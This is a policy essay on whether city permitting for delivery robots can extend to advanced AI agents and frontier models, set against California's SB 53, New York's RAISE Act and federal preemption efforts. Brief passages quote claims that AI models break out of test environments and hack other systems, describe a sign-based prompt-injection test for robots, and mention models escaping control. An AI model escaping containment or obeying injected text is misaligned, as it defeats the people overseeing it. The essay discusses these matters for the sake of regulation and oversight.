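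The harms from advanced AI are harder to see than those from street devices. A passerby could not photograph the kind of intrusion that Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, describes in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), where she complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

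Device permitting also assumes that a city can learn from small failures, which is a less safe assumption for advanced AI. If a machine completes *n* independent trips without a certain kind of failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 deliveries without a collision, a city can be 95 percent confident that a robot has fewer than about three collisions per 10,000 deliveries.

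A city can learn something useful about a 50-pound robot from a modest number of trials without an accident. For an accident that could kill hundreds of people, a city might want the rate to be below one in ten million, and it would need about 30 million trials without such an accident to show that. The trials wouldn't really be independent either, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

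### Two cases

Suppose a company runs 50 delivery robots on a general-purpose model that it rents from an AI developer. Simple software on each robot handles emergency braking. The model interprets the camera images, decides what to do about a blocked path and talks to customers.

Suppose the same developer sells an agent to the city's residents over the internet. The agent answers email, pays bills, books appointments and writes software, and it runs in data centers three states away.

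| Permit condition | Robot: could the city check? | Robot: could it impose a cost? | Agent: could the city check? | Agent: could it impose a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on numbers | Yes, by counting robots | Yes, with fines or a smaller fleet | No, only the developer knows how many copies are running | No |
| Staged expansion | Yes for new areas, partly for new software | Yes, by withholding the next stage | Only in the city's own offices | Only as a customer |
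| Human supervision | Partly, by timing responses | Yes | Only in the city's own offices | Only as a customer |
| Incident reports | Mostly, by comparing them with complaints | Yes | Rarely, since victims may not know that an AI was involved | Very little |
| Insurance | Yes, from the policy | Yes, by refusing a permit | Only for the city's vendors | Only as a customer |
| Inspection | The machine fully, the model only by its behavior | Yes | Only by using the agent as any customer could | Only as a customer |
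| Revocation | Yes, by looking at the sidewalk | Yes, by removing the robots | Only for the city's own accounts | Only by ending its own contracts |

The table assumes that state law lets the city license robots. Most of the second and third columns would not apply to an Iowa city, because Iowa bars local robot licenses.

### What a general-purpose model changes about a robot

Permits work well for delivery robots because the robots' failures happen on sidewalks, where a city can see that a robot has blocked a curb ramp without understanding the model that controls it. But existing permits treat the robot as fairly stable, and a rented model could change overnight while the robot looks the same. A test the robot passed in March might therefore be of little use in predicting its behavior in April.

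The solution is to phase in new software as well as new territory. A permit could name the model version, require notice before the company changes it, and limit the new version to five of the 50 robots for two weeks before the rest get it. The city would depend on the company's records to confirm which version each robot had. It could still compare complaints about the five with complaints about the other 45, but with so few robots, a small difference could easily be chance.

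The model's developer also doesn't hold the permit. If the robot behaves badly, the delivery company may not know why, or may blame a supplier the city has no dealings with. Cities faced a similar problem with scooter parking and solved it by charging the rental company for what its riders did. They could likewise hold a robot operator responsible for its model, and the operator could try to recover its losses from the developer under their contract.

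A fault could also affect several companies at once. If three operators rent the same model, a limit of 50 robots per company still allows 150 robots to fail in the same way at the same time. This is a good reason for the city to record which model each company uses. It could then suspend all the robots that run on a faulty model, and only those.

Inspectors would need a few new tests. Models that take instructions in ordinary language can sometimes treat other text as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. An inspector could test for this, without access to the code, by holding up a sign that tells the robot to open its lid or cross against the light. The test would catch crude failures, but a robot that ignores one sign might obey a better-worded one.

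Insurance needs the least adjustment. A small robot's weight and speed limit the harm it can do, whatever software it runs, so a $1 million policy could cover most of the injuries it is likely to cause. Human supervision needs more thought. A remote worker can help when a robot sends an alert, but a model that confidently misreads a situation may never send one. The city could test for this by staging a blocked path and timing how long a person takes to step in.

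### Why the agent mostly escapes

A fleet cap works because each scooter provides about the same amount of riding. AI agents have no comparable unit. A developer can start a thousand copies of an agent in seconds, or give one copy the work of ten, so a company could meet a limit on copies without reducing the work its agents do. Limiting the number of users would be clearer, but the city would have to decide whether commuters count toward the limit, and only the company would know the total.

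Staged expansion makes sense for AI agents, but the stages should be based on what an agent is allowed to do, not where in the city it is used. A sensible developer would first let an agent read and draft, then let it spend small sums with the user's approval, and only later let it act alone. A city could follow these steps when its own departments adopt an agent, but it has no practical way to stop residents from moving to the next stage.

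Supervising AI agents closely would take a lot of people. Suppose each agent asks for approval six times an hour and a careful check takes two minutes. Each agent then needs 12 minutes of review an hour, so one person can supervise five. If 10,000 residents had agents running at once, 2,000 reviewers would have to be on duty. In practice the residents would have to do the checking themselves. Many would probably start to approve requests without reading them, and a city inspector couldn't tell from outside who was doing this.

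Insurance against ordinary mistakes, such as a payment sent to the wrong person, seems feasible, but it does much less for the largest risks. California law treats a risk from advanced AI as catastrophic when a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. San Francisco's minimum insurance for delivery robots would cover 0.1% of $1 billion in damage.

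A city could test an agent by opening an account and giving it tasks. This would help show, for example, whether the agent gives correct advice about city services or refuses to help a stalker find somebody's address. It wouldn't show whether the model can break into a power company's network, which is dangerous to test and takes specialists to judge. It also wouldn't cover models that a developer uses internally and hasn't released.

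Revocation is the part of device permitting that would fail most completely for advanced AI, because a city cannot withdraw street access from a company that delivers its product over the internet. Even if the city somehow persuaded the developer to refuse local users, a resident could connect through a server in another city.

### What California leaves to its cities

California law already limits which local rules could apply to advanced AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025, that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and their management of catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

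Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk must also reach the law's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage.

The clause probably matters most in San Francisco, where two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have their headquarters. Without the clause, the city could have tried to regulate them through its power to license local businesses.

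A local rule survives if it concerns smaller harms, or companies that use a model rather than develop one. San Francisco's 2017 and 2019 device ordinances predate the cutoff, and would probably survive anyway because they regulate machines on sidewalks. The table below checks some possible local rules against SB 53's clause and a similar clause in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The table's entries are interpretations of the two texts, and no court has ruled on either.

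| Possible local rule | Under SB 53 | Under the FRONTIER Act, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Robots may not stop on curb ramps, whatever model runs them | Allowed | Allowed |
| Robot companies must tell the city which model they use | Allowed | Probably allowed, since the duty falls on the model's user |
| City departments may buy AI only from vendors that share their safety tests | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
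| Businesses must report harm that their AI agents cause to residents | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if it doesn't cover developers |
| Frontier developers must send the city their assessments of catastrophic risk | Displaced | Barred |
| Frontier developers must pass a city's catastrophe test before serving residents | Displaced | Probably barred |

California took this power from cities without creating a state permit to replace it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Texas at first did the same with driverless cars, but California at least imposed reporting duties and penalties when it took away the cities' power.

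The penalties go up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them, whereas city attorneys can sue under SB 1246, the robotaxi law.

SB 53 gives local agencies a small role in emergencies. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police department or another public safety agency with jurisdiction.

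After that, cities might not get information back from the state. The statute allows the state to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list cities. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so a fire chief couldn't get one that way either. The state's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will combine incidents and leave out names.

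### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the original on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amended act closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment also defines the largest developers by revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

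New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives the deadline as 72 hours. According to the same summary, the final act does not require outside audits and covers only models that companies develop or operate in New York. Large developers will pay assessments that fund the oversight, much as scooter companies' fees pay for city inspectors.

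The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If New York City wrote its own safety rules for the same developers, a company could argue that only the state may now regulate the subject, and each rule the new office issued would strengthen that argument. The city's laws on how employers or landlords use AI would be easier to defend because they address a different activity.

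### Washington tries to overrule the states

The first and broadest attempt at preemption was a moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states and municipalities from enforcing nearly any rule on AI, according to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI. Delivery robots navigate with AI, so the moratorium could plausibly have applied to some sidewalk permits, although people disputed its exact scope. The Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on July 1, according to Hung (2026), a law article.

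President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December 11 executive order, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

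An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so its effect depends on lawsuits, agency rules and how much states fear losing federal grants. The order refers to state laws and doesn't mention cities, but the same constitutional arguments could apply to city laws. A state that risked losing federal money over a local AI law would also have a reason to preempt it.

The order also called for a bill to preempt state AI laws, except lawful rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own purchases and use of AI. In March 2026, the White House gave Congress a fuller version of its position. It said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but should keep zoning power over AI infrastructure and control over their own use of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt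 states*.

Members of Congress have since moved toward narrower preemption at different speeds. Roll Call described the June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as a three-year preemption of state laws. The draft was aimed at laws on developing models. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), it would have overridden a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that the draft would bind local governments as well as states.

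Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would ban new state and local duties for AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. General laws would still apply, as would rules on how companies deploy AI and how people use it. The bill would also preserve state purchasing rules, but the summary doesn't mention local ones, so cities would be wise to ask for clearer wording.

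The bill contains the closest thing to a device permit's emergency suspension. The secretary of commerce could restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Anyone who ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

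The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to check their risk management and give it access to unredacted records at any time. This is much closer to an inspection than the forms and fact sheets cities use now. But each developer would choose and pay its own inspector, which is a familiar conflict of interest, and the bill calls for annual reports on whether the inspectors remain independent.

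A September Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The outline that Jacobs released in November with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would instead set federal safety requirements as "a floor – not a ceiling" and let states add to them.

None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

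### A voluntary federal review

For now the federal government relies on the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials must develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and decide which models are capable enough to need attention. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

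The executive order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). On paper, a company therefore needs more permission to test three delivery robots in San Francisco than to release an advanced AI model nationwide.

In practice the government has been stricter. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in effect. A June commentary from the Institute for Law & AI said that what it called the Fable incident, after one of Anthropic's models, proved that the country needs a lawful and transparent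 way to handle such risks. It judged the Obernolte-Trahan draft the best attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The withdrawal shows that revocation can work on advanced AI when the government has power over the company's whole market. It also shows why device permits spell out the grounds for suspension and how to appeal, both of which San Francisco's robot operators know before they start.

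### The case for a local role

Cities will often be the first to deal with problems caused by advanced AI. If an AI agent disrupts a hospital's records or a city's water billing, local staff will probably notice before state officials do, as San Francisco's fire crews did with stalled robotaxis.

A city doesn't need authority over developers to prepare for AI incidents. It could name one office to receive urgent reports under SB 53, teach its emergency dispatchers what to ask, and keep a log of suspected incidents. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, so a city employee could report serious ones from the log.

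The log would be most useful for harms that SB 53 doesn't cover. An agent that empties one resident's bank account will usually fall outside the state's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. But a hundred such complaints in a month could be evidence of a fault that matters elsewhere. City staff would probably need training to recognize when an AI was involved, as New York's misrouted calls about hiring software suggest.

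Opponents of local AI rules are least inclined to restrict how cities buy AI. A city that buys an AI agent for its benefits office can require notice before the vendor changes the model, test the agent on old cases and cancel the contract if it fails. As a customer, the city can set most of the conditions that it can't impose on agents in residents' homes. Members of the GovAI Coalition could jointly ask vendors for the same terms.

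Courts limit how states and cities can use their purchasing power. In 1986 the US Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that denied state contracts to companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already governed. A city therefore faces less legal risk when it demands tests of the product it is buying than when it boycotts a developer over an unrelated model.

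The strongest argument for local oversight of AI is that cities can control machines in public space, and this control will cover more AI as companies put general-purpose models into robots. Cities already have staff to handle complaints and the power to clear a sidewalk. A state office that studies catastrophic risk is unlikely to deal with a robot that repeatedly blocks a bus stop.

Supporters of local rules also point out that good rules spread, as San Francisco's facial recognition ban did. Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York then adopted a similar law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft in Congress borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws and from an Illinois bill, the only one of the three to require outside audits.

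But a state started that chain, and SB 53 now stops California cities from starting another on catastrophic risk. Cities are more likely to be copied on subjects they know well, such as contract terms or rules for robots that run on rented models.

Hung argues more broadly that the pressure to centralize AI policy weakens the ability of states and cities to govern, which is hard to rebuild once lost. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of how Congress handled earlier technologies offers some support. It found that Congress rarely took over a whole policy area and didn't need to settle the division of power all at once, because regulators experimented and industries adapted.

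### The case against

The Carnegie Endowment's history also supplies a good test for preemption. Congress has usually acted only when both state laws differed and the industry had formed a national market, in which the savings from scale outweighed the benefits of local choice.

Advanced AI models meet that test much better than delivery robots do. A narrow sidewalk may justify a lower robot speed limit in one city, but it is hard to think of a local condition that would make training a model safe for Oakland and unsafe for Berkeley.

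Scott Peters, a congressman who supports the FRONTIER Act, said it would provide uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state" patchwork, according to Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The United States has more than 19,000 municipal governments, so if even one in a hundred wrote safety rules for AI developers, companies would face about 190 sets of rules. They could probably afford the lawyers, but their safety staff would spend time on paperwork from which nobody would learn anything new.

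Few cities could judge the answers they received. New York's consumer agency missed most of the possible violations in employers' published hiring audits, and assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is far harder. Very few people can do that assessment well, and a national regulator would struggle to hire enough of them. A hundred cities competing for the same people would mostly make the shortage worse.

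Local AI rules would also protect residents too little. A city that keeps dangerous robots off its sidewalks makes those sidewalks safer, even if the next city does nothing. But even if a city could keep a dangerous AI model away from its residents, they would still be exposed to a pathogen or cyberattack that someone created with it elsewhere. The city would bear the full burden of the rule and get almost none of the benefit, which is the usual reason to move a decision to a larger government. For the same reason, even national rules will probably leave gaps unless other countries adopt similar ones.

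The most serious objection is that some harms can't be undone. Device permits depend on the city being able to correct a problem after it appears, but nobody can impound every copy of a model once its weights have spread, and pausing a service doesn't stop an infection that is already circulating.

For risks like these, someone with access to the model has to test it before release and have the power to block the release. California's law doesn't require that either, since it allows developers to publish their risk assessment on the same day they release the model.
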